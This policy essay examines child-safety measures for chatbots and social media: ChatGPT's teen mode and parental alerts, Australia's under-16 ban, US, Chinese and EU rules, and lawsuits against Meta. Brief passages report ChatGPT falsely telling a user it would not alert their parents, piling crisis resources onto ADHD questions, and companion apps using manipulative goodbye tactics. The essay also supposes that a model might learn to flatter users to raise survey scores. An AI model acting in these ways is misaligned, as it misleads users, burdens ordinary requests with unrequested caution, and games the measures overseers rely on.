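OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and changed the product. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and, in January 2026, software that estimates a user's age from signals such as conversation topics, hours of use and the age of the account. Accounts that appear to belong to minors get the teen version automatically, and adults placed there by mistake can prove their age. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, turn off memory or voice, and receive alerts, but they can't read the chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

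The institute tested the age estimate with accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as lockers, puberty and middle-school homework, and some stated outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account moved to the teen version. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that it deliberately waits for several signals and may need two weeks, during which it applies some weaker protections. The seven-day test was too short to rule this out. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in trouble, and a plain statement of age seems a good enough reason to apply the full protections while the system waits for more signals.

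Quiet Hours worked in the institute's tests until someone changed the time zone on the device. A more basic weakness is that a teenager must agree to link accounts and can unlink them at any time. Ambrose prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to bans. But the institute argues in *what we still need to know about the new chatgpt for teens* that, based on experience with social media, parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Young people who ask chatbots for help and tell nobody may be the least likely to link their account to a parent's.

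### Crisis detection and alerts to parents

Crisis detection usually means software that scores messages for signs of danger and flags those above a threshold. Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. As an illustration, suppose that 0.15% of a million users are at risk, and that the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- **Correctly flagged:** 0.95 × 1,500 = 1,425 people
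- **Wrongly flagged:** 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985 people
- **Missed:** 75 people

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flagged users, about one in eight, are at risk.

What a company should do with a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Showing a helpline number to seven people who don't need it does little harm, so a low threshold makes sense. But a teenager who keeps seeing the number may stop reading it, and ChatGPT gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that needed none.

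Alerts to parents need much better odds than one in eight, because a false alarm can reveal a private question, start a frightening argument and teach a teenager to hide the next one. A correct alarm can also be dangerous if the parent is part of the problem. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father.

At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged conversations before anyone contacts a parent. If reviewers in the example alerted parents in 90% of the true cases and dismissed 90% of the false alarms, 56% of alerts would be correct. But the number of at-risk users whose parents got no alert would rise from 75 to about 218, and staff would have to read 11,410 cases.

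Waiting for a second flag before alerting a parent would also reduce false alarms. If errors were independent, 93% of users flagged twice would be at risk. But they aren't independent, since a teenager writing a grim novel could set off the detector every evening. Waiting also means that a first, explicit disclosure may not trigger an alert, even though a parent could help most at that point.

The institute's testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The institute's wider testing produced four alerts, all for accounts with a long record of such conversations, and none included the time of the chat that triggered it. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message.

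OpenAI replied that accounts need about three hours to finish linking and that much of the testing had happened too soon, but the institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. Brinsa describes a second test, in which the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, set up four linked pairs of accounts in October 2026 and waited at least a day before asking ChatGPT about the same kinds of danger. The British and Irish parents got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian parents never got one.

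The linking delay can't explain the two missing alerts, and a long history can't be essential for an alert, since the other two accounts were new. Four pairs are too few to tell whether the countries, the reviewers or chance caused the difference. For now, parents shouldn't treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

Some of the institute's other findings should also be treated with caution. The share of crisis replies naming a helpline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. OpenAI says its own, larger data show helplines appearing more often for under-18s. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other firms it evaluates, though that would be a reason to expect a gentler verdict than "unacceptable risk".

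A company could resolve much of the uncertainty about parental alerts by publishing how many it sends, how quickly it sends them, and how many parents later say they were justified. It should also tell teenagers truthfully whether their parents may be alerted. In one test, ChatGPT told a user that it would not contact their parents, even though parental alerts were switched on.

### Judging products by later well-being

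A company could decide which version of a product to release by assigning users to versions at random, waiting a month or more, and then asking them about loneliness, contact with friends and whether they were glad of the time they had spent on it. The wait matters because first impressions can change. In Kirk's trial, people at first found the warm models much more engaging than the cold ones, but the difference shrank by more than half over 20 sessions.

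A large platform has enough users to detect tiny effects. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 2 × (2.8/0.02)² ≈ 39,000 survey answers per version. If only one person in fifty responds, the company must survey about two million users per version, and it must check that the versions didn't change who answered. It should also use these answers only to evaluate the product, not to train it, because a system trained to raise its well-being scores might learn to flatter people shortly before the survey.

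Engagement is a more convenient target because a company can measure it the same day and earn money from it. Luo's platform makes money from advertising, gifts to live-streamers and sales, all of which depend on the time users spend in the app. In the earlier example, cutting a session from five items to three tripled the user's benefit, but the company would lose two-fifths of its chances to show an advertisement, and its accounts would not show the loneliness it had prevented.

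Companies' interests sometimes coincide with their users'. The Chinese platform ran its sleep campaign partly because exhausted users may eventually leave. Harming users can also be expensive. Character.AI told the bankruptcy court that high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, had left it without enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). But companies face these costs years after they earn the revenue. A company that gives up engagement on its own may also lose users to a rival that doesn't, whereas statutory duties could bind both companies.

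## Should the law keep minors out or change the product?

Lawmakers and courts have tried keeping minors off certain products, changing the products, and making companies pay for harm. These approaches overlap. If a law removes autoplay only for under-16s, companies have to identify those users, just as they would under a ban, and that usually means checking adults' ages too. Rules that cover every user don't require age checks.

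| Measure | Status | Whom it protects | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's minimum age | In force since 10 December 2025 | Under-16s | Ten platforms must take reasonable steps to stop them holding accounts |
| US state laws on companion chatbots | In force in three states, due in nine more in 2027 | All users, with extra rules for minors in ten states | Tell users they are talking to an AI; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
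| California's AB 1709 | Signed in September 2026 | Under-16s | Social media companies must drop "addictive" features or exclude these users |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Minors | Time limits, safety plans and alerts to parents for chatbots |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | Companies must not foster dependence or obstruct users who want to leave |
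| Meta's settlement with US states | Agreed in August 2026 | Under-18s | Time limits, a night-time block and age checks |

### What Australia's ban has changed

Australia's law applies to Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. It sets no penalties for children who keep an account. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, is evaluating the law with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* surveyed more than 4,000 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the ban began, and about 1,000 of the same families three months later.

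| | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used social media at least daily | 61% | 58% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Felt that not having social media meant missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who didn't know that their child used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

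Most children who had accounts kept them, mainly because the platforms' checks were weak or missing. Half of those who still had an account (50.2%) said the platform had never checked their age, according to Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*. Some of them may have passed a check without noticing, because platforms can estimate age from behaviour without asking. Other children had accounts that listed them as 16 or older, or had passed a check that overestimated their age. Few had used another person's ID, a parent's help or a VPN, which hides a user's location.

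Use fell by less than account ownership because children can still watch many videos without logging in. If everyone with an account was also a user, the share who used these platforms without an account of their own rose from 33.5% (85.9 − 52.4) to 39.4% (81.5 − 42.1). So for every ten children who lost their accounts, about six, on balance, kept using the platforms without one.

The number of removed accounts is a poor guide to how many children have left social media. The government had counted more than 5 million removed accounts by June, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). But Australia has only about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so a ten-point fall in account ownership is about 200,000 children. Many of the removed accounts were presumably duplicates or abandoned, and some children may have opened new ones.

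### Why it is too early to judge well-being

eSafety found very little change in how much time children spent on sport or with family and friends, or in problems such as losing sleep to the internet. This doesn't show that leaving social media has no effect, because so few children left. Suppose that losing an account improves a child's mental health by 0.17 SD, the average benefit that Burnell and colleagues found for people who cut down. With 10.3% of children losing accounts, the average for all children would improve by only 0.103 × 0.17 ≈ 0.02 SD. If children's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.6, a survey of 1,000 children has an 80% chance of detecting a change of

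2.8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)/1,000) ≈ 0.08 SD.

Even if the ban were helping or harming every child who lost an account, this survey would probably not detect it.

Australia's law applies to all children under 16, so researchers have no unaffected group of the same age for comparison and can't easily separate the law's effects from those of the school year or of growing older. Comparing children just under 16 with those just over it would partly help, but many have friends on the other side of that line, and a 16-year-old may use an app less because younger friends have left. eSafety plans further reports until 2028.

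Haidt and Rausch want everyone to leave together, so that nobody misses out by leaving. Australia hasn't tested that idea, because 42% of children still have accounts, but the fall in the share who felt they would miss out is slight evidence for it. The rise in messaging could also be good if children are writing to friends instead of watching strangers, but eSafety doesn't know whether the ban caused it.

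The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying. Children may be hiding their use, or parents may assume the law has ended it. A child who gets into trouble on an account they aren't supposed to have may also be slower to ask for help.

### Penalties and the High Court case

A platform does not break the law just because a child still has an account. To win a penalty, eSafety must prove in court that the platform failed to take reasonable steps. Whether it failed depends on which steps were available, how well they work, what they cost and which ones the company took. Meta said that determining age online is a challenge for the whole industry, while Snap said it had locked 450,000 accounts (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban* (2026)). Meta's argument would be a better defence if a platform had checked a user's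 age and got it wrong than if it had not checked at all.

In June 2026 the government said it would double the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and give eSafety more power to demand evidence. By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026). InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the doubled maximum at A$109.2 million, or about US$76 million, while the Associated Press still gave the old maximum in November. US$76 million is only a little over three hours of Meta's 2025 revenue.

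Australia's High Court may strike down the ban. On 3 November it began hearing two challenges, one from Reddit and one from a rights group called the Digital Freedom Project. Both argue that the ban violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)). Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026).

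According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), the government's lawyer replied that the burden is slight, partly because children can still view some content without an account. This access weakens the ban in practice, but removing it would make the ban harder to defend in court. As of early December, the judges had apparently not ruled.

Other governments want similar limits. In November 2025, Denmark announced plans for a minimum age of 15, and Malaysia announced plans for 16. France's National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15 in January 2026. Australia's experience suggests that governments should decide how platforms will check ages before these laws take effect.

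### Checking everyone's age

A stricter age check lets fewer children through but wrongly turns away more adults. Suppose software estimates age from a selfie, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The table shows the share of people who would pass at two settings.

| Real age | Pass if the estimate must be at least 16 | Pass if the estimate must be at least 18 |
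|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7% | Under 1% |
| 15 | 31% | 7% |
| 17 | 69% | 31% |
| 19 | 93% | 69% |

With an age limit of 16, the looser setting lets in nearly a third of 15-year-olds. The stricter one stops most of them but also turns away 31% of 19-year-olds, who would have to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document. Privacy advocates object that this creates records linking people's names to what they read, and that anyone who lacks documents or won't hand them over loses access.

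Regulators reply that companies can check age without documents. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office promises in *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) that Meta's new system will identify minors accurately without making users submit government identification. That removes one privacy risk but may increase another, since a company that infers age from behaviour has to analyse everyone's behaviour. Meta already does this to target advertisements, so the extra intrusion may be small, but it would be larger on a service that now collects little data.

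### Twelve state laws on companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots are already in force in New York, California and Hawaii. Similar laws take effect in 2027 in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Their other requirements differ considerably, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson show in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026).

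- New York and Rhode Island have no special rules for minors. The others generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards for continued use, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking an adult's help.
- Most of the rules for minors protect only users whom the company knows, or has good reason to think, are under age. In Colorado and Georgia, companies must also estimate users' ages, although Georgia limits this duty to cases where the risk of sexual content justifies it.
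- Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.
- Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions.

Connecticut's rule could prove the strictest. Users can get a language model to produce almost any text if they try hard enough, so few companions would be legal for minors if the rule were read literally. Companies might then exclude minors, which would turn the product rule into an age limit in practice.

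How these laws define a chatbot may matter even more than the duties they impose. Most apply only to chatbots that act like a person and sustain a relationship over many conversations, while five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation. A law that covered only purpose-built companions would miss most of the people in Kirk's British survey who had used AI for company, since they mainly used general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT now remembers past conversations, so it might fall within the narrower definitions, but a company could argue otherwise.

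Every state except Hawaii also exempts chatbots used for business or for narrow functions, such as a character in a video game. These exemptions make sense, since a bot that tracks parcels doesn't need a suicide protocol. But technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026). Companies can fairly reply that they know their products best and that vague rules would burden harmless ones. A legislature could test any proposed exemption by asking whether a lonely teenager could spend an evening confiding in the exempted product.

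### California's new laws

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 bills on children's use of the internet. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that one of them, AB 1709, makes social media companies choose between turning off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for under-16s and excluding that age group altogether. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the bill defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban. Newsom replied that parents "can't compete with the algorithms".

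Both could be right. Companies can keep their younger users if a plain feed of posts from friends satisfies the law, but excluding those users will be cheaper if nearly every way of ordering or displaying posts counts as addictive. Even if a plain feed is allowed, the law may disappoint its supporters, because the Chinese video app that Luo and colleagues studied keeps people watching for long periods even though they have to swipe for each new video.

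SB 1119 limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to write safety plans and build in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the parents, and it could face legal liability for failing to act. This could encourage too many alerts, because a company that risks a lawsuit over every missed case but no penalty for a false alarm will lower its threshold for alerting parents. False alarms already outnumber true ones when danger is rare. Lawmakers could limit needless alerts by protecting companies from liability when trained staff review a case promptly and in good faith.

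OpenAI backed SB 1119, a law that will regulate the company, and said it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". OpenAI already had parental alerts and a version for teenagers, so it stands to gain from a rule that makes its rivals build them too. Its support therefore isn't proof that the law is weak.

### China's rules on emotional AI

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes China's rules for services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Companies must not excessively cater to users, induce dependence, damage their real relationships or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This exit rule would outlaw most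 of the goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular apps, and it protects adults without age checks.

Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other emotional services. Adults who show signs of dependence must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If someone's life seems to be in danger, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

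The final rules are milder than the draft that Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*. The draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm, and the legal scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger's sudden appearance could make things worse. The draft also required companies to get separate consent before training models on users' conversations, but the final version requires this only for sensitive personal information. Singer and Sheehan had expected the government to soften the training rule because it would have slowed China's AI companies.

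The exclusions are wide. The rules leave out work assistants, customer service, education and services that answer factual questions, although people can confide in an assistant that was built for spreadsheets. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft China's technical standards, has proposed regulating the behaviour and not the product. Under Hong's test, a conversation would count as emotional if the system met at least two of three conditions:

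1. It is actively recognising the user's emotions.
2. What it recognises affects its replies.
3. It responds in a structured, empathetic style.

This would cover ChatGPT when it consoles someone but not when it fixes their code. That distinction would be hard to enforce because a language model detects a user's mood as part of processing the text and has no separate emotion detector for an inspector to find. Regulators would probably have to judge by how the replies look.

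Fines reach only about $30,000, but the authorities can order a service to close. Companies must also file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check the filings. This gives regulators much more control than the American approach of letting users sue afterwards. But the same rules restrict free expression by banning content that harms the nation's "honor" or spreads rumours, and they reduce children's privacy by letting parents read summaries of their use. Other countries could adopt the rule on goodbyes without the other measures.

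### Europe and Washington

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, which for Meta would have been about $12 billion in 2025. In 2024 TikTok permanently withdrew a scheme that gave EU users points for watching videos, after the European Commission opened a case about its addictive effect. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations also broke the law. TikTok can contest that view or offer changes before the Commission decides whether to impose a penalty. The Commission has also been investigating Meta's designs since 2024.

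Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

The wording supports both sides of the dispute about intent. "The effect" suggests that a company can break the law without meaning to, while "purposefully" suggests that someone, or something, must have acted on purpose. A chatbot that learned to flatter because users rewarded it would be a hard case. The requirement of significant harm is another obstacle, since a hint that keeps someone chatting for 82 extra seconds is unlikely to meet it unless a regulator could add up the effects over thousands of evenings. The Commission also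 plans a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would address addictive design and might not require such serious harm.

The US federal government has done less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into how leading chatbots affect children. The inquiry can uncover internal documents, but it doesn't oblige companies to change anything. Senator Josh Hawley has also introduced a bipartisan bill to protect children from "predatory AI chatbots".

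### Verdicts against Meta and YouTube

Lawsuits can force changes where legislators have not acted. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies appealed in July.

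Meta responded that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app, but the jury was deciding only one woman's case.

Meta takes in its $4.2 million share of the damages in about 11 minutes. The case matters because it was the first of more than 20 test trials meant to guide thousands of similar suits, and 3,000 verdicts of this size would cost Meta $12.6 billion. Punitive damages can also make up for people who never sue. If a fraction s of harmed users sue and win, each award must be 1/s times the winner's loss for the company to pay for all the harm it causes. Doubling KGM's damages would be enough if half of all harmed users won in court. Far fewer will, so companies would still pay for only part of any harm if awards were like this one.

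Technology companies have long relied on Section 230, a federal law that limits their liability for what users post. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect them from claims about the design of their own products. A New Mexico jury also found against Meta in a case brought by the state. In Australia, Meta faces a class action over alleged harm to children (iTnews' *Meta sued in Australian class action*).

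### The settlement with 47 states

Meta's August 2026 settlement goes further than any of these verdicts. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not New Mexico. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Texas reached a separate deal for more than $1 billion, as reported in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

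California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and its Massachusetts counterpart list the changes for users under 18. They include:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- no access between midnight and 6am without a parent's permission, and no notifications at night or during school hours
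- pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes in total
- an option to switch to a feed without personalised recommendations
- no cosmetic-surgery filters, and hidden like counts

Within a year Meta must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart to an agreed standard of accuracy.

A limit on two apps may simply move teenagers to TikTok, so the settlement unusually ties Meta's terms to those of its rivals. If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour, its night-time block will run from 10pm to 7am, and it will pay the states up to $4.9 billion more. The states therefore have a strong financial reason to pursue the other companies. Meta would pay more but would run less risk of losing teenagers to rivals with looser rules. Until then, the two-hour limit may affect few teenagers. American teenagers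 average about three hours a day across all platforms other than YouTube, so the typical teenager probably spends less than two on Meta's apps.

The critics quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) think the settlement leaves too much of the product unchanged. Jennifer King of Stanford notes that it doesn't address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain, whose organisation also sues chatbot companies, says it relies too heavily on parental controls and not enough on changing the algorithms that keep children from leaving. Jain's objection is stronger for the feed, which stays personalised unless a teenager switches it, than for the time limits. Most parents never turn on optional controls, but the time limits are on unless a parent removes them, so they still apply to children whose parents never change the settings.

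Researchers may struggle to find out whether any of these measures work. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. According to CyberInsider, Meta will also give a new research foundation data from users who consent, though those users may not be representative. The commitments to the time limit and night-time block last only five years, so researchers would need to start measuring before the changes take effect.

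### Free speech and isolated teenagers

Some of the settlement's critics say the states obtained concessions that courts would have struck down if a law had required them (Jackson 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Haley Hinkle of the children's advocacy group Fairplay argues instead that Meta admitted the law can regulate design when it asked a court to approve the changes. Her argument is weak, because a company can agree to things that a government has no power to impose. A better reply to the critics is that a time limit or a pause treats every post alike, whatever opinion it expresses. Such limits still reduce how much a teenager can read and write, so a court would have to weigh that loss against the evidence that they benefit minors, which is thin.

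Isolated teenagers could lose the most from a ban. In the Australian survey, a small proportion of children found it harder to communicate or felt less connected to their peers, while others reported better relationships and less pressure to be online. Messaging apps remain available, which helps children who already have friends to write to. They are less help to a gay teenager in a small town, or a teenager with a rare illness, who used social media to find people in the same position. eSafety could ask these groups separately in its later surveys, because an average over all children would not show how the ban affects them.

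Changing the product usually preserves the support minors get from it, so it makes sense to try that first when the harmful feature can be separated from the useful one. For example, banning AI companions from ignoring a user's goodbye would remove nothing users need, and applying the ban to everybody would require no age checks. An age limit is easier to justify for romantic role play with a 13-year-old, because the feature that attracts the user is also the danger, although enforcing the limit brings errors and a loss of privacy. Feeds are the hardest case because the recommendations that keep a teenager up at night can also introduce them to people who share their problems. Removing personalisation would reduce some of the harm and some of the benefit.
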